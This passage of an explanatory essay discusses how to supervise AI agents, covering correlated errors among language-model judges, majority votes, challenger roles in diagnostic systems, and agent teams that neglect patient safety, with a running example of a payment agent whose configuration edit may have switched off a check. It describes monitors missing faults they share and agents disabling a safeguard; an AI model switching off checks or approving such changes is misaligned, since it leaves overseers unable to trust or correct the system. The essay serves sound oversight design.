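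Physicians have to decide to ask for advice, and they may rarely do so. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors consulted a diagnostic program only about 2% of the time. An AI supervisor that requests a second opinion only when its confidence is low will also rarely request one if it is overconfident, so developers should choose in advance which cases get a second opinion.

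A triage note that mentions heart failure favours one explanation, whereas these early lists had an average of 17 diagnoses in random order. But if a developer gives three reviewers the same incomplete list, all three may miss the same fault. Withholding the list from one of them would keep the reviewers' judgments more independent.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are probably tempting to anyone, but more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them.

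A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the correct answer.

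Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The three reviewers who share a judgment half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they count as 1.5 independent reviewers. Kohli's nine LLMs came from seven model families and judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their correlation was 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

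The correct answers in that test were majority opinions among 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But models also shared errors on tasks with definite outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

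Newer models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper doesn't identify the cause. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this pattern, because good judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

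Adding weaker models can make a panel much more independent but only slightly more accurate. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The majority vote was right 90.0% of the time with the six models and 91.5% with all eleven. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The paper's introduction says that the mixed panel was the most accurate, but this was true on only one of the two datasets in its main comparison.

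Shared errors are a particular danger when one model supervises another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If the supervising layer and the payment agent both wrongly treat a check as redundant, the layer will approve switching that check off. Moving the review to a new conversation can reduce leniency, but it won't correct an error that both models share.

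### Assigning a challenger

Some systems assign one participant to argue against the leading diagnosis. In an early example, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), copies of GPT-4 played a hospital team. A junior doctor proposed a diagnosis, a colleague acted as devil's advocate, a senior doctor looked for biases, and a recorder took notes. The team discussed 16 cases that real physicians had misdiagnosed, going through each case five times.

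The junior doctor's first diagnosis was wrong all 80 times. After the discussion, its top two diagnoses included the right one 61 times (76%). This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the junior doctor had been told to make swift assumptions and the final answer allowed two guesses. Ke and colleagues tested three versions of the team, but each had a devil's advocate, so the results can't be used to measure what that role added. They also didn't test having the same model reconsider its answer alone.

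*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, in which one model plays five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests to distinguish between them, a third monitors costs, and a fourth checks for consistency. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

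They tested it on difficult published cases, in which the system had to request each piece of information:

| | Correct | Average cost of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the orchestrator | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in the orchestrator, set for higher accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the cheaper setting, the orchestrator hardly improved accuracy but cut the cost by more than two-thirds. These comparisons use all the roles at once, so they don't isolate the challenger's contribution. Because one model plays every role, the challenger may also share the mistakes of the diagnosis it criticizes. Its proposed tests can still help, because their results don't depend on the model's diagnosis.

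### Responsibility for the whole system

Reviewers may also find a problem and leave it to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

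The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- Review of each programmer's work by an assigned reviewer, by other programmers or by the manager.
- The same three kinds of review with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
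- A group chat.
- A safety lead, one programmer with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any part of it.
- A document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap. The group chat helped somewhat with two models. The safety lead worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, both in this task and in a second one, building a news recommender, though in the second task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

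To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The gap was 18 points after adjusting for testing, 17 after also adjusting for noticing harm, and 4 after also adjusting for attempts to fix it. Much of the gap was associated with whether anyone tried to fix a problem, and reviewing more work wouldn't necessarily lead agents to try more often.

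This analysis can't prove that acting on problems caused the better scores. Sonnet also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task. A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient would score 100%. The safety document, for example, seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious.

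All members of each team ran on the same Claude model. The teams built software or, in further tests, wrote consulting proposals, so this is only indirect evidence about supervising an agent. But several reviewers supervising an agent could have the same problem. In the payment case, one reviewer might notice the edited configuration and assume that the reviewer responsible for configurations will deal with it. Someone needs to be responsible for explaining the zero and have the authority to run a test.

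### Another opinion or a new test

After the supervising layer finds the edited configuration, the probability of a fault is 0.67. Suppose it shows the trace to the three reviewers from the start of this section, and all three report no fault. If their errors are independent, the probability of a fault falls to:

(0.67 × 0.027) / (0.67 × 0.027 + 0.33 × 0.729) = 0.07

If they share one judgment half the time, it falls only to:

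(0.67 × 0.164) / (0.67 × 0.164 + 0.33 × 0.815) = 0.29

At a probability of 0.29, letting payments continue would cost an average of $2,900, so halting them for $2,000 would still be cheaper. The $100 check would be worth $1,420 at that probability and $560 at 0.07, so it should be run in both cases, even after three reassuring opinions.

A test can reveal evidence that isn't in the trace the reviewers read, but it is useful only if the competing explanations predict different results. Rerunning last night's payments through the old configuration and reading the usual error record would be a poor test by itself. The count would be zero if the fix had worked, and also if the logging was broken. Deliberately wrong payments, of a kind that the edited check should catch, separate the explanations better:

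| Explanation | Wrong payments under the current configuration | Wrong payments under the old configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fix | Appear in the error record | Appear |
| Broken logging | Do not appear | Do not appear |
| Check switched off | Do not appear | Appear |

If the wrong payments appear under the current configuration, neither fault can explain the zero. If they appear only under the old configuration, the explanation that the fix worked has failed its test. Both conclusions hold regardless of how many reviewers favored the rejected explanation.

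Opinions are still useful for deciding what to test. One reviewer might suggest that no payments came in that night, which nobody else had considered. A majority vote would discard that idea, but the supervising layer can check it by counting the payments. It can ask each reviewer for an explanation and a result that would prove it wrong, then start with the easiest test that distinguishes between the leading explanations.

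Tests can mislead too. If the logging is broken and the check is also switched off, the wrong payments won't appear under either configuration, which is the same result as when only the logging is broken. After repairing the logging, the layer has to submit the wrong payments again under the current configuration before it closes the case.
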